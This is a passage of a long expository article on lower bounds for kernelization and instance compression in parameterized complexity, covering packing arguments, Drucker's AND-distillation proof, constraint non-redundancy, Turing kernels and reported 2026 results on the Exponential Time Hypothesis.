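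In Lipton's story, Bob sends the alien a single message, but Dell and van Melkebeek let the two exchange messages back and forth. The first party has the instance and must work in polynomial time. The second has unlimited computing power but sees only what the first party sends. The first party must know the answer at the end, and only the bits it sends are counted, not the replies.

A compression is the special case with one query and a one-bit reply. The model also covers procedures that make many queries, each of which may depend on earlier replies. If b + c is less than d, nᵇ queries of nᶜ bits each are not enough to solve d-SAT.

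When the partner's replies don't count toward the total communication, the first party can send far fewer bits, because the partner can ask for exactly the information it needs. Suppose the first party holds a very long string and wants to know whether it is on the partner's sorted list of a million strings. Instead of sending the string, it can send about 21 one-bit answers to questions about whether the string comes before some other string.

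The lower bound still holds. The partner never sees the instance, so the bits it receives determine its replies and therefore the whole conversation. If the first party sends at most c bits, fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ different conversations are possible. Fortnow and Santhanam's counting proof then works with conversations in place of output strings. The advice is a list of conversations that end in "no", including the partner's replies. To check a bundle of instances, the checker plays the first party, reads the replies from a listed conversation, and accepts if every bit it would send matches, so it doesn't need the partner. The limit of O(t log t) bits for t instances therefore applies to conversations too.

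### Fitting many instances into one graph

Dell and van Melkebeek first prove a bound for Clique, with the number N of vertices as the parameter. A graph with N vertices takes about N²/2 bits to describe. Suppose a conversation of N^1.9 bits were always enough. Placing t graphs of s vertices side by side gives N = s × t, so N^1.9 is far more than t and there is no contradiction. This arrangement is wasteful because it leaves the possible edges between different graphs unused.

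If the t graphs instead fitted on about s × √t vertices, they would take about s^1.9 × t^0.95 bits. With t = s^40, that is s^39.9 bits for s^40 instances, or less than one bit per instance, which the counting proof rules out. The same calculation works for any exponent below 2, but t must be larger the closer the exponent is to 2.

Their Packing Lemma provides such an arrangement. Take a grid with s columns and p rows, where p is a prime number at least as large as s. Each instance gets a line y = ax + b, calculated modulo p, which passes through one point in every column. Two different lines share at most one point, so two instances can share a point but never an edge, which requires two points. There are p² lines, so about √t rows are enough for t instances.

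The instances are 3-SAT formulas with s clauses. Each point on a formula's line represents one clause and becomes three vertices, one for each literal. An edge joins two literals from different clauses of the same formula unless one negates the other. A clique of s vertices within one formula then contains one literal from every clause, no two of which contradict each other, so the formula is satisfiable.

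However, edges from several formulas might together form a clique that belongs to none of them. For any three neighboring columns, let a be the slope of the line from the clique's first point to its second, c the slope from the second to the third, and b the slope from the first to the third. Going from the first point to the third directly or through the second gives the same climb, so a + c = 2b, and a, b and c are evenly spaced. If no three different permitted slopes are evenly spaced, then a, b and c must be equal, and the three points lie on one line. This holds for every three neighboring columns, so the whole clique belongs to one formula.

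For example, no three of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14 are evenly spaced. With p = 29, using these eight numbers as slopes gives 8 × 29 = 232 lines, so 232 formulas fit into 29 rows instead of 232. Raphaël Salem and Donald Spencer proved in 1942 that such a set can contain p^(1−o(1)) numbers, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as p grows. The restriction on slopes therefore hardly affects the exponent for large p.

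Swapping edges and non-edges turns Clique into Vertex Cover. A clique of s vertices becomes a set without edges, and the other N − s vertices form a cover. For larger d, the proof replaces edges with sets of d vertices and lines with polynomials of degree at most d − 1. Any d points determine such a polynomial, so about t^(1/d) rows are enough. This rules out a bound of O(N^(d−ε)) bits for the problem of covering sets of size d. Each set becomes a clause requiring at least one of its vertices to be chosen, and O(N) extra variables encode the limit on how many vertices can be chosen. For d ≥ 3, this gives the theorem about d-SAT.

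Dell and Marx (2018), in *Kernelization of Packing Problems*, avoided the number theory by starting from a more convenient NP-complete problem. Its instances are graphs with two sides, U and W, each divided into k groups of n vertices. The question is whether one can choose a vertex from every group so that each chosen vertex in U is a neighbor of each chosen vertex in W. To merge t instances, they make √t copies of each side, assign each pair of a U copy and a W copy to one instance, and draw that instance's edges between the two copies. Within each copy, they join all vertices from different groups. Different copies of the same side have no edges between them, so a clique can use only one copy of U and one of W. A clique of 2k vertices is therefore a solution to one instance.

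With k = 5 and n = 10, merging 10,000 instances this way takes 200 copies of 50 vertices, or 10,000 vertices in total. Placing the instances side by side would take a million vertices.

### Bits and vertices

The bound for Vertex Cover in terms of N also holds in terms of the cover size k, because k is at most N. Vertex Cover therefore has no kernel of O(k^(2−ε)) bits, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly. Buss's kernel has at most k² edges and takes O(k² log k) bits, so its exponent is optimal.

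This is compatible with the kernel of 2k vertices, because those vertices can have up to k(2k − 1) edges between them. If an algorithm always returned a core with 2k vertices and k^1.9 edges, a list of the edges would take O(k^1.9 log k) bits, which the theorem excludes. A kernelization that returns 2k vertices must therefore sometimes return a dense graph.

The theorem also limits the number of vertices. It rules out a core with k^0.99 vertices, which would take at most k^1.98 bits. But it does not rule out reducing 2k vertices to 1.9k or 1.1k, since graphs of all these sizes can have about k² edges. Limits on the constant factor need other arguments, such as the one from hardness of approximation, which applies to kernels that preserve covers.

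Drucker mentions another such argument, for planar graphs, that assumes only P ≠ NP. Jianer Chen, Henning Fernau, Iyad Kanj and Ge Xia showed in 2005 that, unless P = NP, no kernelization that never increases k can always reduce planar Vertex Cover to 1.332k vertices. One proof uses the four color theorem. In a four-colored planar graph with n vertices, leaving out the largest color class gives a cover of at most 0.75n vertices. If n is at most 1.332k, then k is above 0.75n, so the answer is yes. If n is larger than 1.332k, the kernelization returns a smaller planar graph. Repeating these steps would solve every instance in polynomial time.

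Dell and van Melkebeek extend the bound of k^(2−ε) bits to a large family of problems that ask whether deleting k vertices can give a graph a certain property. The property must still hold after vertices or edges are removed, and it must hold for infinitely many graphs but not all. The bound for Feedback Vertex Set follows from taking a Vertex Cover instance, adding a new vertex for each edge, and joining it to both endpoints. Every original edge is then part of a triangle, and breaking all cycles takes exactly as many deletions as covering all the original edges. Thomassé's kernel has at most 8k² edges, so its exponent is also optimal. The bound still allows a kernel with O(k) vertices, far fewer than the 2k² + k in Iwata's. If there is a polynomial kernel for deleting k vertices to make a graph planar, its exponent must also be at least 2.

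For d-Hitting Set, the result for sets of size d shows that the sunflower kernel with O(kᵈ) sets is also close to optimal.

### Packing problems

Packing problems, which ask for many disjoint objects, can differ greatly in kernel size from problems that ask for a few vertices meeting all such objects. Feedback Vertex Set has a quadratic kernel, but finding k vertex-disjoint cycles has no polynomial kernel under the standard assumption.

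In d-Set Matching, the task is to find k disjoint sets in a collection of sets with d elements each. Sunflowers again give a kernel with O(kᵈ) sets. Exact Set Cover is the case where the k sets must cover every element, so Dell and Marx's lower bound for it applies here too, and the exponent d is optimal for d ≥ 3. (For d = 2, the problem is in P.) To prove the bound, they start with t instances whose elements fall into d classes, where each set contains one element from each class. They then make t^(1/d) copies of each class, which gives t ways to choose one copy of every class, one for each instance.

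Dell and Marx also need to prevent a solution from mixing instances, so they add sets arranged in rings, in which neighboring sets share one element. In a ring with an even number of sets, the only way to cover each shared element exactly once is to take every other set. There are two ways to do this, and each covers a different group of outside elements. They link several rings so that exactly one copy of each class remains for the sets of the original instances to cover.

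Packing k disjoint copies of a fixed pattern into a graph is a special case of set packing. The sunflower kernel gives O(kᵈ) edges for a pattern with d vertices, but the graph's structure sometimes allows far fewer. If the pattern is a star with s leaves, we can delete any edge at a vertex with more than (s + 1)k neighbors. If a solution uses that edge, the other k − 1 stars leave enough neighbors free to build a new star around the vertex without it. After these deletions, a little more cleaning leaves O(k²) edges. This exponent is optimal, since Dell and Marx rule out O(k^(2−ε)) edges for every connected pattern with at least three vertices, even when the copies must cover every vertex of the graph.

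Koana and Kumabe (2026), in *Kernelization for H-Packing Revisited*, found that removing a vertex from the pattern can make the smallest possible kernel larger. Their example is a star-like pattern with seven branches of two edges each. Adding an eighth branch of one edge makes it easier to replace parts of a copy with other vertices, so the kernel needs fewer vertices.

| Pattern | Edges in a known kernel | Ruled out, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly |
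|---|---|---|
| Star | O(k²) | O(k^(2−ε)) |
| Path with 4 vertices | O(k^2.5) | O(k^(2−ε)) |
| Path with 5 vertices | O(k³) | O(k^(2−ε)) |
| Clique with d ≥ 3 vertices | O(kᵈ) | O(k^(d−1−ε)) |
| Seven two-edge branches | O(k¹⁵) | O(k^(7−ε)) |
| Seven two-edge branches and one single edge | O(k⁶) | O(k^(2−ε)) |

The bounds on vertices and edges differ here as well. For paths with three vertices, Koana and Kumabe cite a kernel with 5k vertices, but the number of edges cannot fall below about k².

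### Coloring

Graph coloring has a polynomial kernel in the size k of a vertex cover when the number q of colors is fixed, with an exponent that depends on q, but not when the number of colors is part of the input. In 3-coloring, a vertex outside the cover has all its neighbors inside it, and it cannot be colored only if three of those neighbors have three different colors. We can therefore replace the outside vertices with one new vertex for each set of at most three cover vertices that have a common neighbor outside, joining the new vertex to exactly that set. For k = 100, this leaves at most 166,750 outside vertices, however many there were before.

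In *Kernelization for H-Coloring*, Berkman and Haviv (2025) generalize this idea. H-Coloring is the problem of deciding whether each vertex of a graph can be assigned a vertex of a fixed graph H so that neighbors are assigned neighbors. If H is a triangle, this is 3-coloring. An outside vertex is stuck if the vertices of H assigned to its neighbors have no common neighbor in H. They define q(H) as the smallest number such that every set of vertices in H with no common neighbor has a subset of at most q(H) vertices that also has no common neighbor. Keeping one outside vertex for each suitable set of at most q(H) cover vertices gives a kernel of O(k^q(H)) bits.

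The best earlier exponent was the maximum degree of H, which can be far larger. For planar H, the new exponent is at most 4, whatever the degree. For almost every graph H, it grows only logarithmically with the maximum degree. For almost every H, O(k^(q(H)−1−ε)) bits are not enough under the standard assumption, so the new bound is within about a factor of k of optimal. If H is an odd cycle of length five or more, q(H) is 2, and Berkman and Haviv rule out any exponent below 2.

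For ordinary coloring with q ≥ 3 colors, Jansen and Pieterse had already closed this gap with a kernel of O(k^(q−1) log k) bits. They used linear algebra to remove the extra factor of k, and Berkman and Haviv extended the method to some other graphs H.

### Which constraints can be thinned out

The linear algebra is easier to see in a variant of SAT where each constraint requires three variables not to be all equal. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, a constraint holds exactly when x + y + z is 1 or 2, which is when (x + y + z − 1)(x + y + z − 2) = 0. Since x² = x for these values, the left side is a linear combination of single variables, products of two variables and a constant. With 100 variables, there are 5,051 of these terms, so at most 5,051 of the polynomials can be linearly independent. An algorithm can keep a largest independent set of them and delete all other constraints, because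 each deleted polynomial is a linear combination of the kept ones and is zero whenever they are. This leaves at most 5,051 of the 161,700 possible constraints. In general, the maximum number of constraints now grows with the square of the number of variables instead of the cube.

If each constraint requires exactly one of its three variables to be true, it can be written as x + y + z = 1, which contains no products. An instance with n variables can then be reduced to at most n constraints, even though the problem is NP-complete. No such reduction is possible for ordinary 3-SAT.

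*Kernelization Bounds for Constrained Coloring* describes a general criterion that Chen, Jansen and Pieterse found for NP-hard problems with n true-or-false variables. Suppose the largest constraints involve r variables. An algorithm can reduce the number of constraints to O(n^(r−1)) unless one of these largest constraints forbids exactly one combination of values, as a clause does, in which case the exponent is r. Allowing more than two values can change the exponent. For example, consider coloring n vertices so that no set in a list of ℓ-element sets has only one color. With two colors, the list can be reduced to O(n^(ℓ−1)) sets when ℓ ≥ 3, but with three or more colors the exponent is ℓ.

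A collection of constraints is non-redundant if, for each constraint, some assignment violates it and satisfies all the others. The non-redundancy of a type of constraint is the size of the largest such collection on n variables. For equality it is n − 1, because if the constraints are drawn as edges between variables, any cycle contains a redundant one. For example, x = y and y = z imply x = z. For clauses of the form "x or y", it is about n²/2, since setting only x and y to false violates that clause alone.

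Non-redundancy and kernel size can differ, because a kernelization can rewrite constraints as well as delete them. For example, satisfiability with two-literal clauses has quadratic non-redundancy but a constant-size kernel, because it is in P. For many NP-hard problems, however, the two exponents agree. According to *Separating Non-redundancy and Chain Length* (2026), Clément Carbonnel posed the major open problem of whether an algorithm can always reduce the number of constraints to the order of the non-redundancy.

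Until recently, every kernel exponent with matching upper and lower bounds was a whole number. In *The Richness of CSP Non-redundancy*, Brakensiek, Guruswami and colleagues (2025) proved that every fraction p/q ≥ 1 is the exponent of some constraint's non-redundancy and, if NP ⊄ coNP/poly, the kernel exponent of some constraint problem. To get 3/2, they start with clauses of three variables and add variables to each constraint. Each added variable must record the values of two of the clause's variables. With 100 original variables, about 10,000 added variables are enough for all pairs, and there are on the order of a million clauses, which is 10,000^1.5.

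Researchers still cannot tell in general which constraints have linear non-redundancy. Brakensiek, Guruswami and colleagues (2026), in *Super-linear Lower Bounds for CSP Non-Redundancy via Shrinking Instances*, identify the simplest unsolved case with true-or-false variables. It builds on a constraint over nine variables in a three-by-three grid, where each row and each column must contain exactly one true value. That constraint can be written as linear equations, so its non-redundancy is linear. The unsolved case also forbids one of the six permitted patterns, the one with the true values on the main diagonal.

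## How robust are the limits, and what do they assume?

The limits described so far apply to merging instances with OR, using preprocessing that never turns a yes into a no. Fortnow and Santhanam left open whether similar limits hold for AND, and for preprocessing that can err in either direction. Andrew Drucker settled both questions in 2012 under the same assumption.

### Why AND needed a new proof

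For some problems, the natural way to merge instances gives an AND. The treewidth of a disconnected graph is the largest treewidth among its pieces, so a graph made by placing many graphs side by side has treewidth at most k exactly when each of them does. The same is true of pathwidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a path.

The disjoint union of 200,000 graphs with 50 vertices each has ten million vertices, but its treewidth is at most 49, so k need never exceed 49. If Treewidth had a kernel of k³ bits, the question of whether all 200,000 graphs have treewidth at most k would fit into 117,649 bits, less than one bit per graph. Bodlaender and colleagues identified ten problems of this kind. They conjectured that no NP-complete problem has an AND-distillation, which would rule out polynomial kernels for all ten.

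Fortnow and Santhanam's counting proof does not help with AND. A single no-instance makes the AND false, so their list of strings certifies yes-instances. This adds nothing, because satisfiable formulas already have certificates.

Fortnow (2012) wrote in *Instance Compression* that the problem had bothered him for a few years and that he would never have found Drucker's proof himself.

### Catching a cheating prover

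Drucker introduces the idea with a story. You are allergic to apples, so you cannot taste whether one is good. Merlin wants to convince you that a particular apple is bad, but you don't trust him. You secretly flip a coin. On heads, you blend his apple with several you know to be good. On tails, you blend only apples you know to be good. Merlin then tastes the smoothie and tells you whether his apple is in it. If his apple really is bad, he can taste it. If he is lying and the apple is good, both smoothies taste good, so he has to guess.

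The apples stand for formulas, the good apples for satisfiable formulas, and the blender for an AND-distillation. Merlin is the prover, with unlimited computing power, and you are the verifier. The game lets the prover demonstrate that a formula is unsatisfiable, a kind of certificate the counting proof could not supply.

Two things could help Merlin cheat. A long output might preserve much of the input, including parts of his formula that he recognizes. And if his formula differs noticeably from all of the verifier's, he might detect its presence even though it is satisfiable. The verifier therefore needs a distillation with short outputs and a varied supply of satisfiable formulas.

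The prover's chance of guessing correctly depends on the statistical distance between the two output distributions, with and without the disputed formula. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. At distance d, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2.

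Drucker works through a distillation that is correct with probability 99 percent and compresses t formulas into 0.01 × t bits. If the disputed formula is unsatisfiable, the distance is at least 0.98, so an honest prover guesses right 99 percent of the time. If it is satisfiable and the verifier chooses the other formulas well, the distance is at most 0.3, so no prover can guess right more than 65 percent of the time. A verifier that played 100 rounds and required 85 correct guesses would almost never reject a true claim of unsatisfiability, and would accept a false one with probability below 1 in 20,000.

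This conversation depends on a coin the prover cannot see, so it is not yet a certificate. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 how to convert such protocols into ones with public coins. Repeating the protocol can then make errors so rare that one fixed sequence of coin flips works for all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. That sequence becomes the advice, and the prover's reply to it is the certificate.

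### Dell's tournament

The remaining step is to find the varied supply of satisfiable formulas. Drucker's general proof uses the minimax theorem. Dell (2014), in *AND-compression of NP-complete problems*, obtained equally general results with a tournament instead. He presents the argument for OR, but exchanging yes and no gives the following argument for AND.

Suppose D is an AND-distillation for SAT that packs t formulas into at most εt bits. Take any t satisfiable formulas and flip an independent fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the bundle. The output has at most εt bits, so on average it contains at most ε bits of information about each flip. Pinsker's inequality then implies that including a formula, rather than leaving it out, shifts the output distribution by a distance of at most √(2 ln 2 × ε), averaged over the t formulas. For 10,000 formulas and 100 bits of output,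 the bound is about 0.12.

The bound holds only on average over the formulas, since D could use one output bit to record whether the first formula is present. Its output is too short to do this for most of them. The bound also applies to the probabilities of outputs rather than to individual outputs. A map that returns 1 when the number of formulas in the bundle is odd changes its output whenever a formula is added, but it still returns 1 half the time.

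Therefore, every group of t satisfiable formulas contains at least one whose inclusion barely changes the distribution of D's output. Dell treats the group as a match and this formula as its winner. An unsatisfiable formula could never win against satisfiable ones, because adding it changes the correct answer from yes to no, which shifts the output distribution by at least 0.98 if D is right 99 percent of the time.

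The advice is a list of groups of t − 1 satisfiable formulas, chosen so that every other satisfiable formula of the same length beats at least one group. For formulas of n bits, the list needs at most t × n groups. Each match has one winner among t formulas, so an average group loses to a fraction 1/t of the remaining formulas, and some group loses to at least that fraction. Dell adds that group to the list, sets aside the formulas that beat it, and repeats the step with the rest.

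To show that x is unsatisfiable, the prover plays the guessing game against every group on the list. The prover can win every game if x is unsatisfiable. If x is satisfiable, either it belongs to one of the groups, which the verifier can see, or there is a group for which the prover cannot reliably tell whether x was in the bundle.

The same argument covers OR, because there are also short proofs that two distributions are close. An OR-distillation for SAT gives a list of groups of unsatisfiable formulas. To show that x is unsatisfiable, the prover names a group that x would win against and proves that adding x hardly changes the output. A single theorem therefore rules out both kinds of distillation, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.

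Dell points out that the proof uses only bundles in which at most one instance differs from the rest. A merging procedure may therefore behave arbitrarily on all other bundles, which can make lower bounds easier to prove. The older method is stronger in another respect, because it also proves limits on conversations with an all-powerful partner. Drucker left extending his results to such conversations as a challenge.

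### Preprocessing that makes mistakes

Some of the best kernels, such as the one for Odd Cycle Transversal, are randomized, so the limits need to account for errors. Drucker's *New Limits to Classical and Quantum Instance Compression* shows how the limit depends on both the error rate and the output size.

A procedure that ignores its input and always returns a yes-instance has an error rate of 0 percent on yes-instances and 100 percent on no-instances. The two rates also add up to 100 percent for a coin flip. Unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly, no procedure can pack t instances of an NP-complete problem with a total error below the value in the table. The values come from Drucker's bounds, with an improvement by Dell.

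| Output bits per packed instance | Ruled out if the two error rates total less than |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.012% |

If the compressed output has 0.01 bits per instance, the limit rules out even a procedure that is wrong 47 percent of the time in each direction. If it has log₂ t bits per instance, where t is the number of instances, the limit rules out only procedures whose total error is below about 1/(8t). For a million instances compressed to 20 bits each, that is 1 in 8 million.

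If the output length doesn't grow with the number of instances t, packing in more instances makes the number of bits per instance arbitrarily small. The limit then applies to any procedure whose success probability is at least 1/2 + 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. Compositions therefore rule out randomized polynomial kernels as well as deterministic ones. Drucker also extended Dell and van Melkebeek's bound of n^(d−ε) bits for d-SAT to randomized compressions that can err on both yes-instances and no-instances.

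In many of these cases, Drucker derives a consequence even less likely than coNP ⊆ NP/poly, namely that every problem in NP would have statistical zero-knowledge proofs with the help of advice. Such a proof convinces the verifier of a claim while revealing almost nothing else. In the guessing game, for example, an honest prover only tells the verifier the result of a coin flip that the verifier already knows.

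The limits also hold for preprocessing on a quantum computer, even though describing a state of q quantum bits can take 2^q numbers. Drucker requires only that some fixed measurement, however difficult to perform, reveal the answer with high probability. The trade-off between reliability and size is essentially the same as for ordinary bits, and for a similar reason. A short quantum state cannot depend much on most of its inputs, whatever measurement the prover makes. These limits rest on a different assumption, that unsatisfiable formulas do not have surprisingly powerful quantum proofs in which the verifier and the prover exchange two quantum messages.

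### Preprocessing that can call a SAT solver

SAT solvers are fast on many practical instances, so a preprocessing algorithm can reasonably use one. For a problem in NP, a single call would solve the instance. Using a solver is useful for problems above NP, where even checking a proposed solution can be hard. In August 2025, Molter and Zehavi defined kernels whose preprocessing runs in polynomial time but may call a SAT solver polynomially many times, with each call counted as one step.

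One example is Clique-Free Vertex Deletion, which asks for at most h vertices to delete so that the remaining graph has no clique of k vertices, meaning k vertices that are all neighbors of each other. With k = 2, this is Vertex Cover. For larger k, proving that a proposed set of deletions works requires showing that no clique of k vertices is left, and nobody knows a short certificate for that in general.

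The problem has a polynomial kernel of the new kind when the parameter is k plus the number of k-vertex cliques in the graph. The algorithm uses the SAT solver to check whether each vertex belongs to such a clique and deletes the vertex if it doesn't, which leaves every k-vertex clique intact. In a graph with a million vertices and 40 cliques of ten vertices each, at most 400 vertices remain after a million calls to the solver. This result needs no unproven assumption.

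Molter and Zehavi prove that a weighted version of the problem has no polynomial kernel when the parameter is h + k, even with a SAT solver, unless Π₂ᵖ ⊆ Σ₂ᵖ/poly. Their lower bound for formulas with two groups of variables relies on the same condition. Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with yes and no answers exchanged.

These bounds therefore assume that Π₂ᵖ is not contained in Σ₂ᵖ/poly, which is the usual assumption, that coNP is not contained in NP/poly, moved up one level. The new assumption is stronger because it implies the usual one, and nobody knows whether the converse holds. If the new assumption is false, a version of Yap's theorem shows that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its fourth level, rather than to its third as in the usual case.

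### The evidence for coNP ⊄ NP/poly

P ≠ NP means that some problems with short certificates have no fast algorithm. The kernel bounds rest on a stronger assumption, that not every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability, even with the help of advice. Every such formula might have a short proof that takes exponential time to find, in which case P would differ from NP but the assumption would be false.

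There is also little hope of deriving the assumption from P ≠ NP by standard methods. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about some fixed set in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed an oracle for which P differs from NP but NP equals coNP when every algorithm can use it. Many standard proofs in complexity theory remain valid with any oracle, but a derivation of the assumption from P ≠ NP would have to use methods that fail with this one.

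The main evidence for the assumption is that its failure would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. This evidence is only as convincing as the belief that the hierarchy does not collapse, which is also unproven.

Random oracles provide further evidence that NP is not contained in coNP/poly. Bennett and Gill proved in 1981 that, with probability 1, NP is not contained in coNP relative to a random oracle, and Drucker notes that their technique extends to coNP/poly. But a statement that holds relative to a random oracle can be false without one. For example, the class of problems with interactive proofs equals the class solvable with polynomial memory, yet the two differ relative to a random oracle.

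Researchers have also proved that particular kinds of certificates must be long. In 1985 Armin Haken showed this for resolution, a simple proof method that combines two clauses at a time. Any resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes, with one pigeon per hole, has exponential length. But other proof systems have short proofs of the same fact, and the assumption has to hold for every possible system.

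### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, a different assumption behind many lower bounds, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed clause length, also counts the satisfying assignments, and runs in 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, times a polynomial in the formula's size.

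OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found it on October 16, and Anthropic also had it formalized in Lean.

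Several researchers have since written simpler proofs. Fortnow recommends Ryan O'Donnell's and reports that OpenAI would work with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its own proof (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, *Computational Complexity* blog, 2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

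The new algorithm has no practical use. For a million variables, log₂ log₂ n / √(log₂ n) is about 0.97, so the exponent would hardly shrink even without the hidden constant. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

Its consequences for theory are considerable, because ETH supported many lower bounds on the running time of parameterized algorithms. For Vertex Cover, it ruled out algorithms that run in time subexponential in k, meaning 2^o(k) times a polynomial. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among the problems that now have a subexponential algorithm through known reductions to 3-SAT. Since Vertex Cover has a kernel with 2k vertices, running that algorithm on the kernel takes time subexponential in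 k.

ETH had implied that no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in f(k) × n^o(k) steps, and therefore that trying all sets of k vertices is essentially optimal. That bound has lost its support, but it may still be true. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) examines which of the old bounds follow from the weaker assumption that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable with k as the parameter. It also proves seven new bounds by showing that a sufficiently fast algorithm for each problem would make Clique fixed-parameter tractable.

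The new algorithm does not yet help with some other problems, such as those whose solution must be a connected set of vertices. For a graph with n vertices, the natural translation of such a problem into a formula uses on the order of n log n variables. The exponent in the running time then grows faster than n, so the algorithm is slower than trying every set of vertices.

The bounds on kernel size, including those for k-Path, Treewidth and d-SAT, still assume that unsatisfiable formulas lack certificates of polynomial length, even with advice. They do not depend on ETH. A record of the new subexponential algorithm's run proves that a formula is unsatisfiable, but it can be as long as the running time, which exceeds every polynomial. Nobody knows how to use such an algorithm to produce certificates of polynomial length.

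The refutation of ETH is still some reason for caution, since the assumption had been widely used for 27 years. But ETH was a precise claim about running time, and the refutation showed only that the exponent can grow slightly more slowly than n. It isn't known to collapse any complexity classes, whereas coNP ⊆ NP/poly would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

On October 7, the day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Fortnow wrote that none of them brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP. He took a similar view of the ETH refutation three weeks later. Solving every problem in NP in subexponential time would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than that. It gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

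By December 3, an AI-assisted proof had settled the Riemann hypothesis, and Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with any choice of weights, and he sees no good way to do that.

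A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. He pointed out that proving the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it. Fortnow's forecast is a judgment about how far current methods are from a proof, and the events of that autumn make such judgments harder to trust.

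If he is right, the bounds on kernel size will remain conditional for just as long, since proving them without assumptions would also prove P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself make them unconditional.

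## Can several small questions or an approximate core do instead?

The limits on kernels apply to preprocessing that must return a single small core and preserve the exact answer. Some problems can be shrunk if one of these requirements is dropped. A Turing kernel replaces the single core with many small questions. A lossy kernel still produces one core, but guarantees only an approximate solution to the original instance. Molter and Zehavi describe these as the two best-known extensions of kernelization.

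### One question per vertex

A Turing kernel is a polynomial-time algorithm that solves a parameterized problem by querying an oracle for the same problem. Each query must have size at most f(k), where k is the parameter of the original instance and f is a computable function. The number of queries may grow with the size of the instance. If f is a polynomial, the problem has a polynomial Turing kernel. An ordinary kernel is the special case in which the algorithm makes one query and returns the oracle's answer.

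*Polynomial Turing Kernels for Clique with an Optimal Number of Queries* (Fluschnik, Heeger and Hermelin, 2021) illustrates the idea with Clique, which asks whether a graph contains a clique of ℓ vertices, meaning ℓ vertices that are all adjacent to one another. The parameter is the maximum degree Δ, the largest number of neighbors any vertex has. Placing many graphs side by side does not raise the maximum degree, and any clique in the combined graph lies within one of the original graphs. Clique therefore has no polynomial kernel in Δ, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.

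But a clique that contains a vertex v consists of v and some of its neighbors. For each vertex v, the algorithm can therefore ask whether v and its neighbors contain a clique of ℓ vertices. Each question involves at most Δ + 1 vertices and Δ(Δ + 1)/2 edges. In a network of a million people with at most 100 friends each, this takes a million questions, each involving at most 101 people and 5,050 friendships. A network of a billion people with the same limit on friends would require a thousand times as many questions, but they would be no larger.

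Clique also has a polynomial Turing kernel when the parameter is the size of a vertex cover. A clique contains at most one vertex outside the cover, so each question consists of the cover and one outside vertex.

These results don't contradict the limit on OR-distillation, which applies only if the output has fewer bits than there are instances. For t graphs side by side, the neighborhood method produces at least t questions, and their combined length is far too great for the limit to apply.

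In both examples, the algorithm can write down all its questions in advance, and the answer to the original problem is yes exactly when the answer to at least one question is yes. Fluschnik and colleagues call this an OR-kernel. Many computers can work on the questions at the same time, whereas Turing kernels in general may choose each question based on earlier answers.

### How few questions are enough

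Each extra question needs another machine or solver call, so Fluschnik and colleagues asked how few questions are enough if the size of each must stay polynomial in the parameter. Let n be the length of the graph's description in bits. They show that O(n/(log n)ᶜ) questions are enough for any constant c, but that O(n^(1−ε)) questions are not enough for any ε > 0 unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly. Both results hold for fifteen parameters, including maximum degree, vertex cover size and treewidth.

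The algorithm can ask fewer questions by combining several into one. If Δ is at most log n, it needs no oracle, because it can try every set of neighbors of every vertex in about n × 2^Δ ≤ n² steps. If Δ is larger than log n, it can put (log n)ᶜ neighborhoods side by side in one question and still keep the question's size polynomial in Δ. In the network of a million people, log n is about 20. Groups of 20 neighborhoods give 50,000 questions about at most 2,020 people each, and groups of 400 give 2,500 questions about at most 40,400 people each.

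To see why much larger savings are impossible, suppose a Turing kernel asked only √n questions. If the input consisted of 10¹⁵ small graphs of 10,000 bits each, placed side by side, it would have about 10¹⁹ bits, and the algorithm would ask about 3.2 billion questions. At 100,000 bits each, the questions would total 3.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, or less than one bit per graph.

Fortnow and Santhanam's counting argument then applies to the sequence of questions and answers, just as it does to conversations with an all-powerful partner.

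This proof requires a merging method whose output grows at most linearly with the number of instances, up to logarithmic factors. If merging t instances produced an input of n = t² bits, √n questions would still be enough to ask one per instance.

The bound limits the number of questions relative to the input's length in bits, and it has to hold for every graph. The hard cases are sparse graphs. A dense graph has far fewer vertices than bits in its description, so one question per vertex is already well below n^(1−ε) for some ε.

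### Ruling out Turing kernels altogether

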